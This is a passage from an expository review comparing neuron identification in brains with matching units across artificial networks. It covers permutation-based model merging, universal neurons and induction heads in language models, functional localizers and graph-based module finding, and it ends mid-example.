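*L*(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − [λ*L*(θ₁) + (1 − λ)*L*(θ₂)]

If the two networks have losses of 0.3 and 0.5 and averaging their weights gives a network with a loss of 1.6, the barrier at the midpoint is 1.6 minus the mean loss of 0.4, or 1.2. Researchers call two networks *linearly mode connected* if the barrier is close to zero.

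Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that permutations account for these barriers. They proposed that if networks are wide enough, the units in most solutions found by standard training can be reordered so that no barrier remains between the solutions.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering the units of separately trained networks can remove the barriers between them. They proved this only for networks with one hidden layer at their random starting weights, before training. Their other evidence came from more than 3,000 trained networks and was mostly indirect. They found that the barriers between separately trained networks were similar to those between randomly reordered copies of a single network, across many designs and datasets. We would expect this if separate runs differed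 only in the order of their units, but similar barriers could also have different causes, so the comparison doesn't establish that a suitable reordering exists.

*Git Re-Basin* tested the conjecture more directly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all three matching methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, weight matching removed it for very wide ResNets but not for narrow ones. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-20 had to be 32 times its normal width and a VGG-16 four times. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

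The results for narrow networks are hard to interpret because the search may have missed a good permutation, or the networks may differ in ways that no permutation can fix. There are far too many permutations to rule out the first explanation, and Ainsworth and colleagues admit that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. They constructed solutions by hand that no permutation can connect. These don't contradict the conjecture, which covers only solutions that ordinary training finds, but they show that any success depends on how training works, not only on the network's design.

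Some of the remaining barrier arises because averaging matched units reduces their variance. If two units have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, their average has only 75% of that variance, so signals weaken as they pass through the merged network. *REPAIR* (2022) corrects this by rescaling the activations after alignment, which reduced the barrier between aligned ResNet50s trained on ImageNet from 76% to 20%. A large barrier is therefore not good evidence that the matching was wrong.

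The conjecture has only partial theoretical support. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu) finds that even in two-layer networks, the barrier remaining after permutation doesn't fall steadily as the networks get wider. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) derives cases in which linear connectivity fails, and notes that such connectivity does not always hold outside computer vision.

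Landmarks would also require matches that are consistent across many networks. If unit 5 in one network matches unit 12 in a second, and that unit matches unit 30 in a third, then unit 5 should also match unit 30. Otherwise the units can't be numbered consistently across all three. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes connecting each pair of networks from connecting many networks with one permutation each. It reports the intermediate result that a single permutation can align two networks at matching points throughout their training. The researchers conjecture that many networks can be connected with one permutation each if they are wide enough.

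### Extending the match to transformers

Permutations are less successful in transformers, partly because the residual stream can be rotated as well as reordered. Theus and colleagues therefore used weight matching to find both the order of the units and heads and a rotation of the stream. They then refined this alignment by training it to reduce the loss of mixtures of the two models, which they call learned matching. Their barriers for small models trained from different seeds were:

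| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Small GPT-2-style language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream only reordered | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, went much further by transforming both models instead of fitting one to the other. They report barriers near zero for language models with 160 million parameters and small barriers for models with billions. For ViT-L, a large vision transformer, every mixture of the two models had ImageNet accuracy above 69%. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to models that send each token through only some of their MLP blocks.

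These results are good evidence that separately trained transformers have much in common, but they are less informative about individual units. Theus and colleagues found that learned matching mainly adjusted the rotation of the residual stream and left the pairings of units and heads essentially unchanged. Li and Shen didn't train the pairings, but kept the ones weight matching had found. The barrier therefore fell a long way with almost no change in which units were paired.

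### Why a good merge does not show that units do the same job

In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) found that weight matching reduces the distance between two networks' weights by only about 7% for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, and by 18% to 20% for simpler networks, though the merged networks still worked well. We might expect a larger reduction if the matched units did the same job.

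They explain this with the singular vectors of each weight matrix, the directions along which the matrix acts separately. A few of these directions affect the output much more than the rest, and weight matching mostly aligns those few. Each direction is a mixture of many units, so the important directions can be aligned between two networks even when many of the individual units are poorly matched.

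Very wide networks don't need to have their units matched before averaging. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito and colleagues averaged separately trained networks with their units in the original, arbitrary order. For a VGG-11 at 16 times its normal width, the averaged network's accuracy was a mean of 1.3 percentage points below that of the original networks, compared with 7.0 points after weight matching. For a ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, the gap was 2.7 points without matching and 5.1 points with it. Randomly reordering the units also gave good results.

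Averaging the two networks' weights works because most units in these very wide networks are rarely active, and the active units of the two networks are seldom in the same positions. Each network's weights also have little effect on the other's activity. Suppose one network used only the first half of a layer and the other only the second half. Their average would contain both networks, each at reduced strength, and would behave like a vote between them. The effect depends on a strong penalty on large weights during training. With a much weaker penalty, large barriers returned for both VGG-11 and ResNet-20.

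Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, turned this into a method by choosing permutations that stop the two networks from interfering with each other, without trying to pair similar units. This produced good merges at smaller widths. They also merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, which weight matching struggles to do. The merged network works even though a unit that helps recognise a 7 may well share a slot with one that helps recognise a shoe.

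Anyone who wants to use matched units as landmarks therefore needs to test the matches on evidence that wasn't used to make them. They could match units by their weights and then check whether the units respond to the same inputs. They could also match units by their responses to one set of inputs and test them on a different kind, or ablate both units and check whether both networks get worse at the same tasks.

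### Networks that keep their unit numbers

Matching is often unnecessary for models that come from the same checkpoint. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a shared starting point removes the ambiguity about the order of units, which is why fine-tuned versions of a model are much easier to merge than separately trained models. If a developer fine-tunes a model for medical questions, unit 447 in a given layer will usually still be the best place to look for the function it had before. Fine-tuning can change that function, so the correspondence needs checking.

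Developers can also build in differences between units before training. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) analyses designs in which each unit has some fixed weights of its own, identical in every training run. If these weights let one unit compute a feature with smaller trainable weights than the other units would need, training will tend to assign the feature to that unit whatever the seed, because training tends to favour smaller weights.

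Bürgin and colleagues show that making units different helps only if the differences matter on the inputs the layer actually receives. If a design permanently hides one pixel from a unit, for example, the unit can still compute nearly everything the others can, because neighbouring pixels usually have almost the same brightness. The features may then end up in different places in each run. When the differences do matter, the fixed weights are a fairly close equivalent of a marker gene, because they identify a unit before anyone knows what it does. But they have to be part of the design from the start, so they can't help with models already trained without them.

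### Aligning two connectomes

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare the wiring of two brains, or of the left and right halves of one brain, but they have the advantage of often knowing that a correct answer exists. *Generative network modeling reveals quantitative definitions of bilateral symmetry* notes that most neurons in a fruit fly larva have a single partner on the other side. Genetic tools reliably label both members of a pair, so researchers can check a match without relying on wiring.

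Researchers use *graph matching* to pair neurons by their connections. For each side, they make a table of how strongly every neuron connects to every other, then look for the pairing that makes the two tables most similar. Graph matching is very close to weight matching, and Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai choose their permutations with a method that follows FAQ, the approximate algorithm that fly researchers use.

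*The connectome of an insect brain* supplemented the wiring with 406 pairs that earlier studies had identified, and kept these "seeds" fixed. It ran the matching algorithm from 50 random starting points, ranked the proposed pairs by how often they came up, and reviewed each one by hand. Confirmed pairs became new seeds for the next round.

Seeds give every other neuron a fixed set of reference points. With 406 seeds, researchers can describe an unmatched neuron by 812 numbers, two for each seed, which record the neuron's connections to and from it. They can then compare these directly with the same numbers for neurons on the other side. In an artificial network, the shared inputs and outputs serve as the reference points. But only the first and last layers of a simple network connect to them directly, so units in the middle have no reference points until their neighbours have been matched.

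*Bisected graph matching improves automated pairing of bilaterally homologous neurons from connectomes* also uses the connections that cross between the two sides to pair neurons. In its worm and fly larva data, the strengths of corresponding crossing connections had a correlation of at least 0.7. If two artificial networks' weights start out uncorrelated and equally large, reducing the distance between them by 7% gives a correlation of only about 0.14, and a 20% reduction gives 0.36. This comparison is rough, because the worm and fly figures come from known pairs and trained weights still contain noise from random initialization. But it suggests that wiring identifies a neuron in these animals much better than weights identify a unit.

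In adult flies, researchers match neurons between brains mainly by location and shape. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares the FlyWire connectome with the earlier, partial hemibrain connectome. After registering the hemibrain neurons to the FlyWire brain, the team scored how closely each one's shape and position matched those of about 62,400 FlyWire neurons, and reviewed the best candidates by hand. They found 3,237 of the 5,620 hemibrain cell types (57%) in FlyWire.

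Types based on finer differences in wiring were much harder to match between brains. Hemibrain researchers had used connections to split some groups of similarly shaped neurons into 640 smaller types, and *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* reports that only 14% of these could be found again in FlyWire. Most of the hemibrain types came from one side of a single animal's brain, so some of the finer divisions may have reflected individual variation or errors in the data. Types of artificial units defined from a single network could likewise reflect peculiarities of that network.

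Location and shape can greatly narrow the search. For the fly's visual system, *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* describes taking the five best matches for each neuron and checking a sample of neurons from each type by eye. This matched most cell types, even though the two brains lined up imperfectly in places. The researchers needed to compare connections in only a few cases, mainly to separate types with similar shapes.

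Position can also determine most matches when researchers want to pair individual neurons. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* matches each FlyWire neuron to the hemibrain neuron most similar in shape and position. If two neurons have the same best match, the one with the higher score keeps it and the other gets its next best. Applied to the table of correlations for units D, E and F, this simpler rule would give a total of 1.8 instead of 2.2, because E would lose R and get S. The rule works best when most neurons have one clearly best candidate, and in a fly brain location alone eliminates most of the others. Hidden units have no location within their layer, but researchers can compare their responses to millions of identical inputs, whereas a connectome doesn't record neurons' responses.

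## Kinds of unit that recur across networks

Most experiments on mouse brains need only a cell of the right type, so finding an exact counterpart for one particular unit may be too strict a standard for artificial networks. Separately trained networks could still have something like cell types if they consistently produce units that do the same kind of job, even if the number of these units and their positions in a layer vary. Units have no genes, so researchers have to classify them by what they respond to, how they affect the rest of the network, or how they are connected.

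### Universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that recur across five versions of GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI language model, trained from different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and recorded the activation of every hidden neuron. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. Several neurons could share the same match, which one-to-one matching would not allow.

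To allow for chance matches among each model's 98,304 hidden neurons, the team replaced the neurons of each layer with random mixtures of them, which amounts roughly to a rotation, and looked for the best match among the mixtures. A neuron's *excess correlation* is

(average best correlation with real neurons) − (average best correlation with random mixtures)

where both averages run over the four other models. Suppose a neuron's best partners have correlations of 0.85, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.77, and the best mixtures average 0.25. Its excess correlation is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this number was above 0.5.

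Only 1,253 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size from another family. The choice of threshold is arbitrary and changes the share a lot. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small and found that 11.3% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. All these shares are small, even though the models shared a design and training data, which should make matches as likely as possible.

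A neuron that had a good match in one model usually had one in all of them. For universal neurons, the gap between the best and worst of the four matches averaged about 0.1. The matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths. These results are encouraging for numbering units consistently across many networks, at least for the few units that are universal.

Universal neurons also look different from the rest within a single model. They are inactive most of the time and occasionally become very active, as we would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing, whereas the activations of other neurons mostly follow a bell curve. Universal neurons also have large weights even though training penalised large weights, so these neurons probably do something useful. A researcher with only one model could use these signs to guess which neurons would recur in others.

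The other 95% to 99% of neurons may still represent information found in other networks. Li and colleagues found that two image classifiers can carry the same information in different mixtures of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues take their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of a model's behaviour.

### Neuron families

To find out what the universal neurons do, the team inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each neuron they measured how much of the variation in its activation each test accounted for. Most of the neurons they could interpret fell into a few families:

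| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or piece of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | Mostly early layers |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, for example one with a comma | Most often layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | Layers 0 to 2 |
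| Syntax | Grammatical properties such as negation or plurals | Throughout |
| Semantic | A topic or setting, such as medicine or places in Canada | Not reported |

Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet had at least one universal neuron. Some families have many members, as a cell type does. For example, the team found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. But few members of a family have nearly identical weights, so neurons that seem interchangeable on common inputs may differ on rare ones.

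These families are defined by what activates their neurons, and the team also used activations to find the universal neurons. A neuron's output weights provide separate evidence. Multiplying them by the matrix that turns the residual stream into predictions shows which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. *Prediction neurons* raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years. *Suppression neurons* lower the probability of such a set, and *partition neurons* raise the probability of one large part of the vocabulary while lowering that of the rest.

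Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the model, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them in the last layers. All five copies of GPT-2 medium showed this pattern, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same one. The proportions of these types at a given depth therefore recur more reliably than most individual neurons do. Similarly, researchers can often recognise an area of the mouse cortex by its mix of cell types.

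Gurnee and colleagues found a rarer kind of neuron, an *entropy neuron*, in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. It had unusually large weights but hardly any direct effect on the probability of any token. When the researchers fixed its activation at higher values, the residual stream vector became longer. The final normalisation divides by that length, so the differences between the model's scores for possible next tokens shrank, and the model became less certain without much change in which tokens it preferred. GPT-2 small has a similar neuron. Each model also has a partner neuron with nearly the opposite output weights, and in GPT-2 medium the researchers confirmed that the partner makes the model more certain.

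Nandan and colleagues tracked the neurons of GPT-2 small through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training to 5.7% at three quarters, and more than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint remained universal at the next. The neurons were most stable in the last layers.

They also report that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions a great deal, while zeroing all the other neurons changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe, since the other neurons make up about 94% of the model's hidden neurons. Until someone repeats the test with groups of equal size, the comparison is weak evidence that universal neurons matter more than others.

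Other researchers have each assigned roles to neurons in only one model. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, names 27 neurons in the last MLP block of GPT-2 small and describes how they work together when the next token is hard to predict. Balogh expects the same arrangement in the last block of deeper models. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, picked out neurons in Llama-3-8B associated with the next word being a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. Their activation patterns reliably predicted the next word's part of speech on new data. These neurons seem to carry grammatical information in Llama-3-8B, but a type of neuron needs to appear in at least two models.

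### Sorting neurons by their weights

Many current language models use *gated* neurons, which have two sets of incoming weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, sort them without running any text through the model. If *x* is the normalised vector in the residual stream, the activation of such a neuron is

*h* = Swish(*w*gate · *x*) × (*w*in · *x*)

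where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron then adds *h* times its output weights, *w*out, to the stream. All three sets of weights are directions in the same space, so we can ask whether the neuron writes in a direction that it also reads. The measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

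This gives six classes:

| Input and output weights | Gate aligned with output (either sign) | Gate unrelated to output |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite directions | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Suppose one direction in the stream represents the prediction that the next word is "review". An enrichment neuron detects this prediction and strengthens it, while a depletion neuron detects and weakens it. A conditional enrichment neuron strengthens it only when something else is present, such as a sign that a verb should come next. An orthogonal output neuron detects one direction and writes to another.

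Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all of them, neurons in the early and middle layers tended towards enrichment and those in the last layers towards depletion. This is consistent with the work of Gurnee and colleagues, who used a different method on older models and found that suppression neurons become more common in the late layers.

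A neuron's class is very useful as a landmark, and is about the closest thing an ordinary hidden unit has to a marker gene. Reordering the units doesn't change these cosines, and neither does rotating the residual stream, because all three directions rotate together. Researchers can therefore compare neurons in two models without first aligning the models or knowing what any neuron responds to.

But it is a very coarse marker. It can show that a neuron strengthens whatever it detects, but not whether it detects "review" or a French verb ending. Many neurons also fall between the classes, and Gerstner and Schütze chose a fairly permissive cosine of 0.5 as the boundary. Parvalbumin is a similarly limited guide to what a cortical neuron does.

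### Induction heads and function vector heads

The best-known recurring part of a language model is a kind of attention head. An *induction head* continues patterns that have already appeared in the text. If a text contains "the cat" and later reaches "the" again, the head makes "cat" a more likely next word. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. At the first "cat", a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer copies information about the preceding word, "the", into the vector for "cat".
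2. At the second "the", the induction head looks for an earlier token whose vector shows that "the" came before it. It finds "cat".
3. The induction head copies "cat" into the prediction.

Researchers identify induction heads with a prefix-matching score, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. They give the model a series of random tokens, repeated once. For each token in the second series, they measure how much attention the head pays to the token that followed its earlier copy. Since the tokens are random, knowledge of which words go together can't produce a high score.

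Olsson and colleagues then ablated heads in small models with attention heads but no MLP blocks. Removing the induction heads eliminated most of the models' *in-context learning*, measured by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. This effect on ordinary text is separate evidence from the heads' attention pattern on random tokens, and most of the neuron families haven't been tested in this way. For large models, though, Olsson and colleagues' evidence was mainly correlational.

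*Function vector heads*, which carry information about which task a prompt sets, also recur. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model has to infer that the task is to give opposites. To find the heads responsible, researchers record each head's average output on such prompts and insert it into a prompt whose example answers they have shuffled. If the model becomes more likely to give the right opposite, the head scores highly.

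In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 language models. Ablating function vector heads reduced the models' ability to learn tasks from a few examples much more than ablating induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Finding an induction head in a new model is therefore weaker evidence of a general ability to learn from a prompt than many people had assumed. This is consistent with the earlier result, because predicting late tokens well is a different ability from learning a task from examples.

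### Populations in recurrent networks

If a network has types of unit, each unit should be replaceable by another of the same type. Alexis Dubreuil, Adrian Valente and colleagues tested this in *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics* (2022). They trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another at every time step, on five tasks that neuroscientists commonly give to animals.

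They restricted the connections so that a few numbers describe each unit completely. In the simplest case, the strength of the connection from unit *j* to unit *i* is

*J*ᵢⱼ = *m*ᵢ*n*ⱼ / *N*

where *N* is the number of units. The number *n* determines how much a unit contributes to the network's shared activity, and *m* how strongly that activity drives it. Each unit also has weights from the inputs and to the output. Taking all of these numbers as coordinates makes each unit a point, and a trained network a cloud of points.

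One bell-shaped distribution describes the whole cloud of units if they form a single population, but several populations require several distributions with different shapes. Dubreuil and colleagues fitted these distributions to the cloud, replaced the trained units with new ones drawn at random from the fit, and checked whether the new network could still do the task. This is a much better test than a clustering algorithm alone, which will split almost any cloud into clusters.

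One population was enough for three tasks: judging a noisy stimulus, comparing two stimuli separated by a delay, and combining evidence from two senses. The other two tasks needed more than one population. In one, the network judged whichever of two stimulus features a cue indicated. In the other, it reported whether two stimuli separated by a delay were the same.

Both harder tasks require the network to respond differently to the same input at different times. In the cued task, for example, the cue pushes one population into a range where its units barely respond to further input. The feature that reaches the output mainly through that population then stops influencing the decision. With a single population, the cue can't turn down one feature separately from the other. Dubreuil and colleagues predict that silencing one population should mainly impair decisions under one of the cues.

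These populations are the closest thing to cell types in this section, since their members are interchangeable and the networks can't do the task without the distinction between them. But the networks were small, and the restriction on their connections made the populations much easier to see. Nobody has done the same with the hidden neurons of a large language model, where replacing every unit with a newly drawn one would almost certainly destroy what the model has learned.

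### Functional localizers

Neuroscientists who study humans also use function to find parts of the brain. Most people's language areas are in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere, but their exact position varies, so a point inside one volunteer's language areas may be outside another's. Researchers therefore run a *functional localizer*, a short task that compares a target condition with a closely matched control. For language, volunteers in a scanner read sentences and then lists of made-up words. The researchers select the places that respond more strongly to the sentences, then study those places in their main experiment.

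*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes a localizer for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think. The localizer contrasts stories in which someone holds a false belief with stories about a photograph that shows something false. Quite different tasks, such as economic games and stories about moral intentions, activate the same brain region, and the region is in roughly the same place in everyone, so the localizer is unlikely to have picked up only a quirk of the stories.

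In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the language localizer to 18 language models. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all 12 words long, and selected the 1% of components that most consistently responded more strongly to the sentences than to the made-up words. These components were coordinates of the residual stream after each block, rather than hidden neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 coordinates each, which gives 131,072 candidates.

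For ten of the models, the team then ablated the selected coordinates and compared the effect with ablating the same number of random ones, averaged over three random draws. Ablating only the top 0.125% clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while the random ablations had little effect. Models given "The quick brown fox" continued with gibberish after the top 1% was ablated. When a random 1% was ablated instead, four of the five models shown finished the sentence correctly, and the fifth wrote that the fox jumped over a lazy lamb.

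The selected coordinates also behaved like the human language areas on material the team hadn't used to choose them. They responded most to normal sentences and least to scrambled nonsense words, with scrambled sentences and grammatical nonsense in between. They responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences. This is fairly good evidence that the localizer found something more general than a reaction to the original sentences.

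In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubt that the ablations show a language network. Some coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and disturbing them makes models break down on any task. A method that compares activation sizes may pick out these coordinates, and setting them to zero would then damage the model for reasons unrelated to language.

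This objection is plausible but weaker than it sounds, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked coordinates with a t-test. The test divides the difference between conditions by a measure of how much the responses vary, so a coordinate doesn't score higher just because all its values are large. Still, a random 1% of coordinates will contain few of those with extreme activations. A control group with equally large activations would settle the question.

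People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about others. By contrast, AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language coordinates can't do any task set in words, because words are its only input. Ablating those coordinates therefore can't show that the rest of the model works without them.

Localizers for other abilities have been much less successful. In the same study, ablating the coordinates chosen by a theory of mind localizer had the expected effect in four of ten models, and a localizer for demanding reasoning worked in three. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five models that also accept images. They added a control group of the least active components and raised the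 number of random draws to 15.

Jamaa and colleagues found that ablating the selected components did not do significantly more damage than ablating the controls on any of their six benchmarks. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active components did more damage than removing the selected ones. Components chosen by the arithmetic localizer also mattered more for theory of mind than those chosen by the theory of mind localizer. They suggest using broader sets of examples, since their theory of mind localizer had only ten stories in each condition. However, ten are enough to find the theory of mind region in a human brain, because its usual position gives researchers a good idea of where to look.

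The choice of method can change which abilities seem to have a location. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranks neurons in 17 models by how much they affect predictions in Chinese or English. Ablating the top Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating the top English neurons did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. Ranking the neurons a different way reversed this asymmetry.

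Hanna and colleagues looked for the *circuit* behind each of ten tasks in five models, meaning the smallest set of connections between heads and MLP blocks that reproduces most of the model's performance. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The others required abilities such as recalling a country's capital. The median overlap between the circuits for two formal tasks was 15%, hardly more than the 11% between a formal task and one of the others. If models had a single language network, the circuits for the formal tasks should have shared many connections.

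But these circuits performed each other's tasks better than their overlap suggests. A circuit for one formal task generally did better on other formal tasks than on the remaining five. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses a localizer and finds shared components within the narrower area of grammatical agreement. Models probably share some machinery for grammar across tasks, but they probably don't have a compact region that a researcher could find once and use for every question about language.

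### Training history as development

Neuroscientists identify many cells partly by their origin. The history of a unit in an artificial network can be traced far more completely than that of a neuron in a mouse. Researchers can save a checkpoint at any step of training, and each unit or head keeps the same number across checkpoints, so they can follow any part of a finished network back to its random starting weights.

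Olsson and colleagues found that in models with at least two layers, induction heads form during a short period early in training. In-context learning improves sharply at the same time, and the training loss curve shows a visible bump. One-layer models never go through this change, because an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed this process in a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and about 3 million parameters. Earlier work had divided the same model's training into stages, in which the model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. Previous-token heads began to form next, followed by induction heads.

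How sudden this looks depends on the measure. The prefix-matching scores changed mostly between steps 9,000 and 17,500 of 50,000, but the connection between the previous-token heads and the induction heads had been strengthening gradually since about step 2,000.

Wang and colleagues trained the model from four seeds, and the jobs went to different heads each time. In this table, "1:6" means head 6 in layer 1, with both numbers starting from zero:

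| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Every seed produced all three kinds of head in the expected layers. The heads' indices within a layer varied between seeds, as permutation symmetry predicts, and so did the number of heads of each kind.

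Wang and colleagues compared the models as wholes using *susceptibilities*. They made many small random changes to the weights, favouring changes that left the model nearly as good as before. For each head and each token in a text, they measured whether changes to the head that harmed the model overall also made that token less likely. If so, the susceptibility is negative and the head probably helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head hinders the prediction. The models have 16 heads, so each token gets a list of 16 numbers, which the researchers treat like a cell's gene expression profile.

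They then used UMAP, a program that biologists use to draw maps of cell types, to place tokens with similar lists near each other. The result is a long, thin shape they call the rainbow serpent. Tokens that most heads help to predict are at one end, and tokens whose prediction most heads hinder are at the other. As the induction heads form, the body thickens and tokens that complete a repeated phrase separate to one side. A "fin" of spaces that follow other spaces grows out of the body. Nobody had noticed before that the model distinguishes these spaces.

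All four seeds developed much the same body, including the fin, through similar changes. They differed mainly in how the fin formed. In seeds 1 and 2, but not 3 and 4, a group of spacing tokens first broke away from the body. Wang and colleagues don't know why, and they studied the last three seeds less closely. They also caution that UMAP can distort distances and that the fin probably depends a lot on how their model splits text into tokens.

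The comparison with embryos is limited because the points in a cell atlas are parts of the animal, while the points of the serpent are pieces of text. The recurring pattern is therefore an arrangement of the model's inputs, and it doesn't directly identify any part of the network.

The same data can also be used to find heads, however. Among the main patterns in how the heads of one layer differ across tokens, the second most important identifies the previous-token and current-token heads in layer 0 and the induction heads in layer 1, in all four seeds. This method relies on changes to the weights rather than where a head attends, so it independently confirms what the prefix-matching score shows. Few other parts of any network can be identified in two such different ways, although it is not yet known whether this works in models of a useful size.

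### Types without a genome

A mouse grows AgRP neurons because its genome contains instructions for making them, and the neurons keep expressing their marker gene even if an experimenter silences their firing. Induction heads form again in each transformer training run because ordinary text is full of repeated phrases and two layers of attention make it possible to exploit that repetition, although the transformer's code and starting weights don't specify these heads.

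Olsson and colleagues tested the role of the architecture by modifying the attention heads so that each could easily combine information from a token and the one before it. This removed the need for a separate previous-token head. One-layer models then developed the in-context learning they normally lack, and in larger models it appeared earlier in training.

Convergent evolution is a similar process in biology. Squid and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, because such an eye forms images well. An anatomist who finds an eye in an unfamiliar animal can guess a lot about what the eye does, but can't assume that its details match those of other eyes. In the vertebrate retina, for instance, the light-sensitive cells are behind other neurons, while in the squid retina they face the light.

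Units that recur across some networks may not appear in others. A new language model will probably have induction heads, since they tend to form in any transformer with several layers, trained on almost any text. A neuron for the letter Q is much less likely to recur, even in a second training run of GPT-2. Changing the training data, the tokens or the design could also remove a type of unit altogether.

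A unit whose type is defined only by what it does can lose that type when its function changes. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads start as induction heads and switch roles later in training. Each head kept its number, so they could trace the change across checkpoints, but someone with only the finished model would have had no reason to suspect it.

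## Finding modules in trained networks

A trained network has layers but no visible regions within them. It may still contain *modules*, which are groups of units more strongly related to one another than to other units. Researchers have looked for modules in weights, activations and the effects of ablation. Clustering software will divide almost any data into groups, so much of the work is showing that the groups are not just an artefact of the method.

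### Turning a network into a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents a neural network as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Each unit, including the inputs and outputs, is a node. Edges join units in neighbouring layers, and the strength of each edge is the absolute value of the weight between the two units, so a weight of −2 counts as much as a weight of 2. In a convolutional network, each channel is a node, and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute values in the filter that connects two channels.

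Suppose we divide the units into *k* groups, *X*₁ to *X*ₖ. The *normalized cut*, or n-cut, of this division is

n-cut = *W*(*X*₁, rest) / vol(*X*₁) + … + *W*(*X*ₖ, rest) / vol(*X*ₖ)

Here *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group *X*ᵢ. For the group's volume, vol(*X*ᵢ), we add up the strengths of all the edges at each of its units, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end. A low n-cut means that the edges between groups have little total strength.

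For example, take six units in three layers, with units 1 and 2 in the first, 3 and 4 in the second, and 5 and 6 in the third. These are the weights of their connections:

| | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Unit 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit 6 | −1 | 4 |

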